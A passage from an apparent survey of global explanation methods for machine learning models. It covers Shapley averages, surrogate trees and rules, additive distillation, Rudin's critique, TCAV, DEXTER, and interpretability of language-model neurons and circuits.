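
Analysts calculate these measures from a limited number of records, so a small difference in importance may be due to chance. SAGE also samples the orders in which features appear, because there are too many to try. Covert and colleagues show that the variance of the estimates is inversely proportional to the number of samples. The program can therefore report confidence intervals and stop once they are narrow enough.

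Testing averages of Shapley values is straightforward if the aim is to describe a trained model. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) treats the values for different people in a test set as independent observations. One of its tests regresses people's actual outcomes on the Shapley values of all the features, to see whether the feature of interest helps explain the outcomes once the others are included.

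Estimating a feature's mean absolute Shapley value is harder if the aim is to learn how features relate to outcomes in the whole population. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, explain that a trained model only estimates that relationship, and its errors bias the average. The bias shrinks with more data, but usually too slowly for ordinary confidence intervals to be valid. Their method adds correction terms for errors in both the model and the Shapley values. The sharp corner at zero in the absolute value function causes another difficulty, so the method replaces the function with a smooth curve that approaches it as the data grow. This gives valid confidence intervals for large samples, which Whitehouse and colleagues say no earlier method did for mean absolute Shapley values.

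A precise estimate of importance still does not show whether a feature raises or lowers the output. *φ-Table* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) proves that a feature can have the highest mean absolute Shapley value and no overall direction, for example if both very low and very high values raise the output. The method fits a weighted sum, a simple surrogate model, to the model's outputs and uses it to give a direction for each of the most important features. The table also reports how uncertain each weight is, how stable it is when the analyst resamples the data, and how much of the variance in the outputs the weighted sum reproduces.

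In the loan model, the weighted sum would give income a positive weight, debt a negative one and customer status zero. It would reproduce only half of the variance, a sign that the weights leave something out. The confidence intervals need some caution, because the features in the table were chosen using Shapley values from the same data and the intervals don't account for this.

### Merging other local explanations

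Averaging works for Shapley values because every applicant has one number per feature. Other local explanations have to be matched before they can be combined. Suppose a method explains each decision of the loan model with a rule, such as "if a new customer has high debt, refuse". Many applicants share a rule, so merging duplicates could leave four rules that cover everyone. Unlike an average, these rules would preserve the interaction with customer status. But two equally short rules fit some applicants, so the method might also return "if income is low and debt is high, refuse", which is correct but redundant.

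Matching is harder for time series, such as heartbeats, because the same pattern can occur at slightly different times. Mekonnen, Longo and colleagues (2026), in *L2GTX*, describe a model-agnostic method for this:

1. For a sample of series from each class, alter parts of each series and see how the model responds. Describe the altered series by events (rises, falls, peaks and troughs), group similar events, and fit a weighted sum that shows which groups matter for the output.
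2. Merge similar groups across series, and record how important each merged group is for each series.
3. Add up the absolute importance of each group over all the series and take the square root.
4. Choose a limited number of series, each time picking the one that covers the most important groups not yet covered.
5. For each group, report the average time of the events, their duration or height, and how much these vary.

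The result is a short list of typical events for each class. In one dataset, neural networks distinguish Arabica from Robusta coffee by the spectrum of the beans. The explanations for Robusta emphasise high peaks in one part of the spectrum, while those for Arabica include lower peaks and troughs in the same part. This agrees with earlier research on coffee.

Mekonnen and colleagues tested L2GTX on two types of neural network and six datasets. They measured faithfulness as the share of variance in the model's outputs that the weighted sums from step 1 reproduce, averaged over the chosen series. This share ranged from about 0.50 to 0.83 and hardly changed when they merged groups more aggressively. They conclude that merging preserves faithfulness, but the measure cannot establish this because they calculated it from the local explanations before merging. Merging affects it only by changing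 which series the method chooses. A more direct test would be to predict the model's output for new series from the final list of events.

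## Simple models that imitate a complex one

A surrogate model takes the same inputs as the complex model and returns an output for each of them, so readers can use it to predict what the complex model will do with a particular applicant. They can rarely do this with curves and importance scores, which describe features one at a time. A surrogate is also simple enough to read, and people study it in place of the original.

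### How to train a surrogate

The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Collect inputs. These can be the original training records without their outcomes, new records, or invented ones.
2. Run the complex model on them and write down its outputs.
3. Train a simple model, such as a decision tree, a set of rules or a weighted sum, to predict those outputs.
4. Run both models on inputs that played no part in the training and count how often they agree. This share is the surrogate's fidelity.

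Step 3 uses the complex model's outputs rather than the real outcomes, so a good surrogate also copies the model's mistakes. If the lender's model refuses people who would have repaid, the surrogate should refuse them too. High fidelity therefore doesn't imply high accuracy. When the output is a number rather than a category, researchers measure fidelity by the average size of the differences between the two models' outputs instead of the share of agreements.

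Leaving out one feature can limit a surrogate's fidelity, as the loan model shows. The eight cases form four pairs of applicants who differ only in whether they are new customers. The model gives the two applicants different outputs in two of these pairs, the one with low income and no high debt and the one with high income and high debt. A surrogate without customer status has to give both applicants in a pair the same output, so it gets one wrong in each of these two pairs. Its fidelity therefore cannot exceed six cases out of eight, or 75%.

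| Surrogate | All applicants | Existing customers | New customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve if income is high | 75% | 100% | 50% |
| Approve if debt is not high | 75% | 50% | 100% |
| Approve existing customers with high income and new customers without high debt | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first two rules both have a fidelity of 75%, but one describes a lender who considers only income and the other a lender who considers only debt. They give different decisions for half of all applicants. Someone who saw only one rule and its score would have no reason to suspect that the other existed. Splitting the score by customer status reveals the problem, and also shows that "approve if income is high" is a perfect surrogate for existing customers.

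The training algorithm can also miss a good surrogate. Most decision tree algorithms choose one question at a time, picking the one that best separates the outputs. In the loan model, customer status alone doesn't separate the outputs at all, so the algorithm starts with income or debt and needs five questions to reproduce the model. A tree that started with customer status would need only three. If the algorithm were limited to three questions, its tree would match the model in at most seven of the eight cases.

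### TREPAN

Craven and Shavlik's tree-extracting algorithm, TREPAN, addresses a weakness of ordinary tree learning. Each question in a tree divides the records into smaller groups, so an ordinary algorithm chooses the lowest questions from very little data. TREPAN can use more data because a trained network can label any number of new examples. When it extends a branch, it generates inputs that satisfy all the conditions leading to that branch and runs the network on them. In the experiments, it considered at least 1,000 examples before choosing each question. However, it draws the value of each feature separately, so it can produce the same kind of impossible record as column shuffling.

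TREPAN also decides where to extend the tree by estimating how much fidelity there is to gain:

potential gain at a branch = share of inputs that reach it × (1 − fidelity there)

A branch that receives 40% of inputs and matches the network on 90% of them scores 0.04. A branch that receives 10% of inputs and matches the network on half of them scores 0.05, so TREPAN extends it first. TREPAN stops extending a branch once the network almost certainly gives every input there the same output, and it stops growing the tree at a size limit. The tree's questions can take the form "are at least two of these three conditions true?", which lets each question test more conditions but makes it harder to read.

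Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four tasks, limiting each tree to 15 questions. For comparison, they trained trees directly on the real outcomes with a standard algorithm, C4.5.

| Task | Accuracy of network | Accuracy of C4.5 tree | Accuracy of TREPAN tree | Fidelity of TREPAN tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters (DNA that starts gene activity) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
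| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Votes in the US Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The extracted trees were more accurate than the C4.5 trees on every task, although the difference for promoters was not statistically significant. They were also smaller. On protein-coding DNA, the TREPAN tree had 10 questions, compared with 155 in the C4.5 tree. So learning from a network can produce a better simple model than learning from the data alone. Craven and Shavlik used tree size as a proxy for comprehensibility and did not test the trees with people.

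### Rules arranged by features the user picks

A single tree may not suit a doctor who wants to know how a model treats smokers and non-smokers. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2019), in *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models*, introduced a method called MUSE (Model Understanding through Subspace Explanations) for questions like this. Its surrogates have two levels of if-then rules. The outer conditions define subgroups, and the inner rules describe what the model does within each one. For the loan model, a user who picked customer status would get:

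- If the applicant is an existing customer: approve if income is high, refuse if it is low.
- If the applicant is a new customer: refuse if debt is high, approve if it is not.

A user who picked income would also get a correct description, but it would take 16 conditions if the rules don't overlap, while the version above takes 8 (counting the outer condition once for every inner rule).

MUSE first lists combinations of conditions that occur reasonably often in the data, at least 1% of the time in the experiments. It then searches for the set of rules with the highest score. Apart from some constants, the score is:

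score = λ₄ × covered − λ₅ × disagreements − λ₃ × overlaps − λ₁ × conditions − λ₂ × shared features

"Covered" counts the records that fit at least one rule. "Disagreements" counts records for which a rule and the complex model give different outputs, and "overlaps" counts records that fit two rules at once. "Conditions" is the total length of the rules, and "shared features" counts features that appear in both an outer condition and an inner rule. The weights λ set how much each term matters. MUSE also sets hard limits, which in the experiments were 20 rules, 5 subgroups and 7 conditions in either part of a rule. When a user picks features, MUSE allows only those in the outer conditions. Finding the best set of rules is computationally hard, and the search is guaranteed to reach only about a fifth of the best possible score, so the results in practice matter more than the guarantee.

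Lakkaraju and colleagues tested MUSE on a neural network that predicted depression from the health records of about 33,000 people. MUSE's surrogate agreed with the network on about 80% of these people using an average of ten conditions per rule, while the other methods needed at least twenty. Ten conditions are still a lot to keep in mind, and MUSE needed no fewer rules than interpretable decision sets, an earlier method.

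In a study with 33 participants, people who saw the MUSE rules answered 94.5% of questions correctly, against 89.2% and 83.7% for two other kinds of rules, and they were faster. Another 11 people saw versions arranged by the features in each question. They got 98.3% right and took about half as long, 78 seconds instead of 160. But the answers were scored against the rules rather than the network, so a participant could answer every question correctly and still be wrong about the network wherever the rules misrepresented it.

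The emphasis on overlaps came from a criticism of LIME in *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju and Caruana, 2017), which presents a forerunner of MUSE. The paper argues that a collection of local explanations does not show which explanation applies to which inputs, while rules with explicit subgroups do.

### Distillation into additive models

A surrogate can also consist of curves. An additive model gives each feature its own curve, reads off one value per feature and adds them up. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, trained additive models on the outputs of neural networks. Distillation is the general name for training one model on another's outputs. If F is the network and h_j is the curve for feature j, the algorithm looks for the constant h₀ and the curves that minimise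 the average squared difference:

(1/n) × Σ [F(record i) − h₀ − h₁(feature 1) − … − h_p(feature p)]²

The results look like partial dependence plots, but the algorithm fits all the curves together so that their sum comes as close as possible to the network's output.

To check that such curves reflect the network, Tan and colleagues trained a network on pneumonia data in which they had replaced continuous measurements, such as breathing rate, with a few broad ranges. The surrogate received only the original measurements, yet its curves had steps at the boundaries of those ranges. The curves are less reliable for correlated features. In a later experiment, the researchers doubled the number of bicycle rentals for temperatures between 15 and 18 and retrained the network. As expected, a bump appeared in the curve for temperature, but one also appeared in the curve for how warm it felt, although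 the change was based only on temperature.

Additive models cannot represent interactions. The closest additive surrogate for the loan model therefore keeps the separate terms for income and debt but drops the products from the formula, which also removes customer status. Its output is correct for applicants with high income and no high debt, and for those with low income and high debt, but is 0.5 for everyone else. Adding curves for pairs of features would make the surrogate exact, but would also add two plots that are harder to read.

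In *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*, Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018) compared distilled models with three other ways to get additive curves: partial dependence, averages of Shapley values, and averages of the network's gradients. They also distilled the network into a decision tree. They used each explanation as a model and measured how well it predicted real outcomes on five datasets. The table gives prediction error for the first two datasets, where lower is better, and AUC for the other three, where higher is better. AUC is the chance, in percent, that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

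| Explanation | Bicycle rentals | Loan risk | Magic (a public benchmark) | Pneumonia | FICO credit data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network itself | 0.38 | 1.91 | 94.1 | 82.2 | 79.4 |
| Distilled additive | 0.98 | 2.35 | 90.8 | 82.2 | 79.4 |
| Distilled additive with pairs | 0.60 | 2.13 | 90.8 | 82.2 | 79.4 |
| Distilled tree | 0.60 | 2.66 | 91.4 | 79.4 | 78.2 |
| Partial dependence | 1.00 | 4.31 | 82.8 | 82.2 | 79.5 |
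| Shapley averages | 1.02 | 5.10 | 89.0 | 82.3 | 79.4 |
| Gradient averages | 1.25 | 6.04 | 81.0 | 81.9 | 79.3 |

Among the additive explanations, distillation was clearly best on loan risk and Magic and about as good as the others on pneumonia and FICO. This is unsurprising, since only the distilled models were trained to match the network. Tan and colleagues conclude that explanations with interactions tend to be even more accurate. That holds for the additive model with pairwise interactions, which was never noticeably worse than the plain one, but the tree beat the plain model on only two datasets. The tree did well on bicycle rentals, where the hour interacts with the type of day.

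Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, tested how well the existing curves convey a model without any further fitting. They added up the curves, as a reader of the plots would, and compared the sums with the model's outputs on 13 real datasets. Shapley-based curves reproduced about 80% of the variance, accumulated local effects and partial dependence about 70%, and LIME 54%. They also proved that partial dependence curves give the best possible additive summary when the features are independent, as in the loan model. When features are correlated, curves that were not fitted to the model's outputs approximate it less well than fitted curves would.

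### Curves or trees

Tan and colleagues also studied how well people could use the surrogates. They recruited 50 people who knew some machine learning, most of them through a course or a doctorate in a technical field, and showed each one explanation of the bicycle network. In the first stage, 24 people saw either additive curves for five features or a four-level tree with the same features. The curves were slightly more accurate than the tree. A tree as accurate as the curves needed six levels and 64 endpoints, and was barely legible on a page.

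| Task | Additive curves | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked the two most important features correctly | 75% | 58% |
| Ranked all five correctly | 45% | 0% |
| Described higher demand in the rush hour | 42% | 0% |
| Worked out how a change in temperature alters the prediction | 33% | 25% |
| Found an error in the data | 33% | 8% |
| Average time | 11.7 minutes | 17.5 minutes |

The results reversed on one task when the explanations had only two features. Everyone who saw a small tree could work out how the prediction would change, compared with 14% of those who saw curves. A weighted sum of two features was the quickest to use, but the people who saw it all described demand as rising through the day and missed the rush hour. People who saw a set of overlapping rules did badly on most tasks.

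The groups were so small that the 33% who found the data error with curves were about four people, compared with one who used the tree. The ranking of features that counted as correct also came from the explanations. Still, the differences make sense. A single curve shows a pattern over the whole day that a tree would split across many branches. To find the output for one input, a reader can just follow a path through a small tree, but with curves they have to estimate heights and add them.

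### Rudin's case against surrogates

If a simple model can imitate a complex one closely, the organisation could use the simple model to make the decisions. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that it should do so when the decisions have serious consequences. The simple model would then be its own global explanation, with perfect fidelity.

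Rudin writes that "explanations must be wrong," because a surrogate that was always right could replace the original model. A surrogate that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong about one case in ten, and Rudin concludes that people can trust neither the surrogate nor the model. This goes a little too far, because anyone who can run the model can check whether the surrogate agrees with it on the case at hand, and can look for groups where the surrogate often fails, as with existing and new customers above.

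Rudin's other objection, that a surrogate may reproduce a model's outputs using different features, is harder to answer. Suppose a tool for predicting reoffending uses age and criminal history but not race. Because all three are correlated, a surrogate based on race could match many of the tool's outputs, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the tool uses race. Rudin thinks that the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a model to COMPAS scores. Further queries about realistic cases may not reveal the error, so it remains unclear whether fidelity is enough, even for a very good surrogate. Rudin would rather call surrogates "summaries of predictions" than explanations.

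The rest of the argument is that complex models often bring no benefit. Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth for data with meaningful features, such as age or number of past offences. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County in Florida, this list of rules had similar error rates:

1. If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict arrest within two years.
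2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

An algorithm called CORELS learned these rules. It minimises the error rate plus a penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, a rule has to reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point to be included. The short list also has practical advantages. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, more than half of all COMPAS questionnaires will contain a mistake. COMPAS also does not account for how serious the current offence is. A judge could see that omission immediately if the model were a list of four lines.

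Rudin also suggests why simple models often do well. A limited set of records usually allows many different models that predict about equally well, and a large, varied collection of good models probably includes a simple one. Rudin presents this as a plausible argument, not a proof. Finding the simple model can take more computing and expert work, but the effort can be worthwhile. In a project on electrical failures in New York, changing the algorithm altered performance by at most 1%, while understanding the models helped the team correct the data and improved the predictions much more.

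### The accuracy gap on tabular data

Recent evidence supports Rudin up to a point. Selbæk and Hammer compared models on eight tabular classification datasets. Four kinds of complex model had an average AUC of 0.917, an additive model trained on the real outcomes had 0.900, and a linear model had 0.883. The additive model therefore put about a fifth more pairs of cases in the wrong order than the complex models did on average. The best complex model for each dataset may have been further ahead, because 0.917 is an average across all four kinds. The datasets were also small, with between 270 and 5,404 records.

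The accuracy gap between additive models and more complex ones depends heavily on the data. Tan and colleagues found no gap on the FICO credit data, and Rudin reports the same from a 2018 competition that asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. On bicycle rentals, the plain additive model's error was more than twice the network's. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that additive models remain competitive on tabular data, particularly small datasets, but lose accuracy where interactions among many features dominate. Calling the gap a "myth" is therefore too strong in general, but a lender should not assume there is one without measuring it.

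The more accurate additive models can also be hard to read. Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that their plots for pairs of features are often so irregular that practitioners cannot check them against what they know. Koike's alternative allows each pair only a simple bell-shaped effect. On six benchmarks, it was about as accurate as ordinary additive models and nearly as accurate as those with unrestricted pair effects.

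### Images, size and secrecy

Rudin's claim about meaningful features does not cover photographs, because a single pixel means nothing. For photographs, Rudin proposes a partly interpretable network that learns typical parts of each class, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow, and classifies a new photograph by how closely its parts resemble the learned ones. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were built from. A viewer can see which parts the network compared, and the comparison determines the output. But a deep network still calculates the resemblance, so this is much less transparent than a list of four rules. The problem is harder for text, since nobody has a readable model that can do what a large language model does.

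Very deep decision trees are also too large to read. An organisation that needs such a tree for accuracy may want a short surrogate to go with it. The surrogate will be wrong in places, but if its errors are known, it can be a more useful overview than the full tree.

Finally, the person who needs the explanation may not be able to choose the model. Rudin attributes the secrecy around COMPAS to the business model, since nobody can charge for each use of three public rules. Rudin therefore considers a law against using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would only require companies to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. Without such laws, an outsider who can query the model can still train a surrogate. This is safer than accepting one from the owner, because surrogates can be built to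 mislead, as *How do I fool you?* (2019) demonstrates with an adaptation of MUSE.

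## Explanations by examples, concepts and internal mechanisms

Surrogates, curves and importance scores usually describe a model in terms of its input features. This works for a lending model because readers understand features such as income and debt. A single pixel means nothing to them, so they would learn nothing from its partial dependence curve. Single words are only slightly more useful, because the meaning of a word such as "bank" depends on the words around it. Global explanations of image and text models therefore use whole examples, concepts such as stripes, or parts of the network that researchers have been able to describe.

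### Prototypes and criticisms

A prototype is an example that is typical of the data, and a criticism is an example that the prototypes represent badly. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, argue that people need both, because prototypes alone rarely convey how varied the data are. Their method, MMD-critic, needs a measure of how similar two examples are. It looks for prototypes that minimise this quantity:

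MMD² = average similarity between prototypes − 2 × average similarity between prototypes and data + average similarity within the data

The algorithm adds one prototype at a time, always the one that lowers MMD² the most. To find criticisms, it calculates a second quantity for each example x and picks examples for which it is far from zero:

witness(x) = average similarity of x to the data − average similarity of x to the prototypes

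Suppose a collection of ten dog photographs has six sitting dogs, three running dogs and one dog in a costume. Two photographs have a similarity of 1 if they are of the same kind and 0 otherwise. The best three prototypes are two sitting dogs and a running one, which give an MMD² of 0.016, compared with 0.26 for three sitting dogs. The dog in the costume is the criticism because its witness value of 0.1 is larger in magnitude than that of a sitting dog (−0.07) or a running one (−0.03).

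Prototypes and criticisms are selected without using a model, so they help explain one only when somebody runs the model on them and looks at the outputs. This check is practical because a person can look through a few hundred photographs but not a million. Google's image software once labelled photographs of Black people as gorillas. A model can be 99% accurate and still make that mistake. Looking at the criticisms might have revealed that the data included too few people with dark skin.

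Readers have to infer the model's rule from the examples. If they see the outputs for four of the loan model's eight cases, sixteen models still fit, one for each way of filling in the other four. The selection of examples also depends on the number of prototypes and the measure of similarity, and there is no correct choice for either. With more prototypes, a group of photographs that supplied the criticisms may get its own prototype.

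### Testing a network for a concept

TCAV, short for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, lets a user ask whether a concept matters to a network even if the concept is not among its inputs. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, describe a procedure that works like this for stripes and zebras:

1. Collect photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs.
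2. Run the network on both sets and record the activations in one layer. An activation is the number that a unit outputs, so a layer of 500 units turns each photograph into a list of 500 numbers.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The direction at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the striped photographs, represents the concept.
4. For each photograph of a zebra, calculate whether the network's score for "zebra" would rise if the activations moved slightly in that direction.
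5. Report the share of zebra photographs for which it would rise.

If v is the concept's direction, with length 1, the calculation in steps 4 and 5 is:

sensitivity(x) = (gradient of the class score at the activations for x) · v

TCAV score = share of the photographs in the class with sensitivity above 0

In a layer with only two units, v might be (0.6, 0.8). Four zebra photographs could then give these results:

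| Photograph | Gradient | Sensitivity to stripes |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2, −1) | 0.4 |
| B | (1, 1) | 1.4 |
| C | (0.5, 0) | 0.3 |
| D | (−1, 0.5) | −0.2 |

Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75.

Any set of photographs produces some direction, even if the photographs have nothing in common. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with different random photographs, typically 500 times, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

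TCAV's developers tested it on networks for which they knew roughly the right answer. They wrote captions such as "cab" on photographs of cabs, cucumbers and zebras, and trained four networks on versions of the data in which the captions were wrong to varying degrees. They then measured each network's accuracy on photographs without captions to find out whether it relied on the picture or the caption. TCAV scores closely matched the results. Fifty people who instead looked at heat maps of individual photographs correctly identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, about as often as by guessing.

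TCAV also showed that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron" in a standard image classifier, and that "arms" mattered more than other concepts for "dumbbell". In a network that graded diabetic eye disease, aneurysms had a fairly high score for the mild grade, although doctors associate them with a more severe one. The network did often mistake mild cases for moderate ones. A doctor who saw the result wanted the network to give aneurysms less weight for the mild grade.

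### Why TCAV is hard to place between local and global

Kim and colleagues call TCAV global because its score describes a whole class. Measured by local mass, it is closer to a cohort explanation, because in a dataset with a thousand equally common classes, a statement about zebras covers one input in a thousand. The evidence for that statement is even more local, since each sensitivity describes the effect of a tiny step away from the activations for a single photograph. The score is only the fraction of photographs for which that step increases the model's output for the class.

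This way of counting can be misleading. Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) note in *Best of both worlds* that a large sensitivity might accompany a rise in the predicted probability from 0.1 to 0.9 or only from 0.9 to 0.92. Taking just the sign loses even more information, since photographs B and C above count equally. To test the consequences, they trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. The bars were red or green, but colour was irrelevant to the answer, and the network classified every test image correctly. TCAV still rated colour as significant in two of the network's three layers. The activations contained information about colour, so the method could find a direction for it, and small sensitivities with a consistent sign were enough to make it significant. Schrouff and colleagues propose a variant that measures the size of a concept's contribution.

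A significant TCAV score is therefore a reason to investigate a concept further, for example by changing it in the photographs and checking whether the outputs change. It does not prove that the network relies on the concept.

### Who chooses the concepts

TCAV tests only the concepts that its users think of. An auditor who never collects photographs of snow will not discover that a network recognises dog sleds by the snow. The direction computed for a concept may also represent something other than its label. When Kim and colleagues sorted photographs of stripes by their similarity to the concept "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes, probably because the example photographs of chief executives showed suits and ties. A model's owner could manipulate the concept examples to get a reassuring result. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) presents attacks that tamper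 with these examples so that an irrelevant concept appears important.

An auditor can reduce these risks by collecting the examples independently, testing several sets of examples for each concept, and publishing the sets. The audit will still miss concepts that nobody thought to test.

### DEXTER's reports on image classifiers

Another approach is to let a program search for whatever excites the classifier. Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025), in *DEXTER*, combine existing models to do this and to write a report on the result:

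1. The language model BERT fills in the blanks in a sentence that describes a picture.
2. An image generator, Stable Diffusion, produces a picture from the sentence.
3. The classifier gives the picture a score for the class under study. The program uses the gradient of this score to adjust a set of numbers that steer BERT's choice of words, and repeats the process until the pictures score highly.
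4. A model that can process images writes a caption for each of 50 such pictures. A second copy receives the captions and writes a report on the classifier's likely biases.

DEXTER needs no training photographs, but it needs access to the classifier's internals to calculate the gradient. The search for words takes about ten minutes per class.

Carnemolla and colleagues studied the five internal features of one classifier that were most active for the class "dog sled". A reference dataset lists all five as incidental to the class, and none of the pictures that DEXTER generated for them emphasised a sled. Unlike TCAV, DEXTER did not require the user to suspect this in advance.

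In a user study, 100 paid online workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk compared pictures from DEXTER and an earlier method, DiffExplainer, with heat maps showing where the classifier responded in real photographs. For each comparison, they said whether the similarity was perceptual (shape, texture or colour), conceptual (meaning or context) or absent. They chose "conceptual" more often for DEXTER and "perceptual" more often for DiffExplainer, and they reported no similarity less often for DEXTER. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.032). This is evidence that DEXTER's pictures resemble what the classifier responds to, but participants did not have to predict the classifier's output for a new photograph.

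Participants also rated the written reports, giving them an average of 4.01 out of 5. The reports described two classifiers that distinguished people in their twenties from people in their fifties, one trained on balanced data and one on data with too many men in one age group and too many women in the other. However, the participants knew about the biases in the data before they read the reports, so they could judge whether a report agreed with what they had been told. The study does not show that the reports would give a reader without this knowledge a correct view of the classifier.

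Two technical tests provide better evidence. Carnemolla and colleagues took the most prominent visual cue from each report and added it to the image generator's prompt. The classifier's scores rose, so the language model had not invented the cues. They also used DEXTER's words to find groups of photographs on which a classifier for blond hair did badly. Retraining with attention to these groups raised accuracy on the worst group to 91.3%, from 47.7% with ordinary training. The retraining required photographs, although DEXTER had found the words without any.

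DEXTER's images show what maximizes a score, which may differ from what determines the output for an ordinary photograph. A report based on them describes the extremes of a class better than its borderline cases.

### Catalogues of a language model's internal features

A language model has far too many possible inputs to list the output for each one. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token prompts. Atakishiyev and colleagues report that Singh and colleagues propose explaining whole language models through their internal parts, the algorithms they carry out and the influence of their training data. Much of the research has focused on the internal parts.

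The obvious parts to describe are the neurons, but many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Researchers have therefore trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions chosen from a very large set:

activations ≈ strength₁ × direction₁ + strength₂ × direction₂ + …

They call these directions features. This report uses the term "internal features" to distinguish them from input features such as income. A language model then writes a short description of each internal feature, such as "city names", based on the texts in which that feature is strongly active.

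The resulting catalogue covers the whole network but is enormous. One set for Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small language model, has about 131,000 internal features for each layer, or roughly four million in total. People can search a catalogue this large but cannot read it all. It also does not show how the features work together, just as a complete list of words would not show how sentences work.

The descriptions can also be wrong. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron that makes the word "John" more likely in two unrelated facts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron's automated description left out John because it covered when the neuron is active, not what it adds to the output. The paper also cites earlier findings that automated descriptions often fit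 poorly and change depending on which texts researchers use to produce them.

Some researchers have recently been more optimistic about understanding individual neurons. Shone and Dunlap estimate that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time in at most about 1% of cases. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata proposes as a working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. The Information called this research controversial in its headline.

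Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, measured how well short descriptions capture the neurons of the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and how many neuron activations matter at all:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Switch off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations | The model's prediction error (its loss) rises by 2.9% |
| Use a neuron's description to tell passages in which it fires from random text | 95% correct |
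| Switch off a neuron and replace its strong activations with ones simulated from its description | This repairs 73% of the repairable damage |

The first result suggests that a catalogue can concentrate on strong activations, though a small average loss could hide larger losses on particular tasks. Telling passages apart is fairly easy when the alternative is random text. For a neuron that responds to Colorado, passages about other American states would be a harder test. The 73% is more informative because it measures whether the description can replace the neuron. But it concerns one neuron at a time, and small errors could add up when thousands of descriptions are used together.

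### Circuits for one task

A circuit shows how a model's internal parts work together. *Circuit Tracing* describes a way to find one by replacing some of a language model's components with more readable ones, trained to approximate the originals. Researchers run this replacement model on a prompt and draw an attribution graph, in which the points are active internal features and the links show how much each contributes to the next. The paper applied the method to simple tasks in an 18-layer model. People used to do much of the work of interpreting a graph, but *ADAG* (2026) automates it with a program that traces the circuit, groups parts with similar roles and describes each group.

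The replacement components do not reproduce the original activations exactly, so the graph also contains error points for whatever is missing. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), which reports a normalised reconstruction error of about 0.16 for its internal features, uses two measures of how much a graph explains:

- Completeness is the share of the input to each point that comes from internal features or the prompt and not from errors, with more weight for points that have more influence on the output.
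- Replacement is the share of the paths from prompt to output that pass through internal features all the way.

Completeness and replacement can differ a great deal. Suppose errors can enter at three successive stages, and at each stage 80% of the input comes from internal features. Completeness is then 80%, but replacement is only 0.8³, or about 51%. Both figures describe the model's computation only on the prompts that researchers traced.

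That limit matters because an attribution graph captures the computation for a specific prompt, as *WASD* (2026) notes. A researcher who traced the loan program only on new customers would find the part that reads debt but could miss the part that reads income. The circuit would be correct for every application in the sample but wrong for the program as a whole. To claim that a circuit applies more widely, researchers have to test it on prompts they did not use to find it, including differently worded ones, and check that changing its parts has the predicted effect. Even then, the circuit explains only one of the many tasks a language model can perform.

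### Models trained to describe their own computations

A further option is to train a language model to answer questions about its own internals. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used existing research tools to produce the correct answers to three types of question, and then trained models to give those answers directly:

- What kind of text activates this internal feature?
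- How would the output change if activations from another prompt replaced the current ones? For example, researchers can run the model on "Paris is the capital of", insert activations from "Rome is the capital of", and see whether the answer changes to Italy.
- How would the answer to a multiple-choice question change without the line "Hint: B"?

The researchers tested whether a model has privileged access to its own internals, meaning that it can learn to explain itself more accurately than another model can learn to explain it. For the second and third types of question, they trained both Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to explain Qwen3-8B. On questions about replaced activations, the trained Qwen gave exactly the right answer 64.0% of the time, compared with 54.1% for Llama. On questions about hints, the figures were 83.4% and 58.1%. Without training, Qwen scored only 5.0% and 8.9% on the two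 types, so it needed training to explain itself accurately.

They trained several models to describe the internal features of Llama-3.1-8B. The first column below shows how closely the descriptions matched reference descriptions, on a scale from 0 to 100. The second shows how well descriptions of activations from ordinary text predicted where similar activations would occur, as a correlation multiplied by 100.

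| Model that gives the explanation | Match with reference | Prediction from ordinary activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the model itself) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B (an earlier version) | 77.0 | 49.3 |
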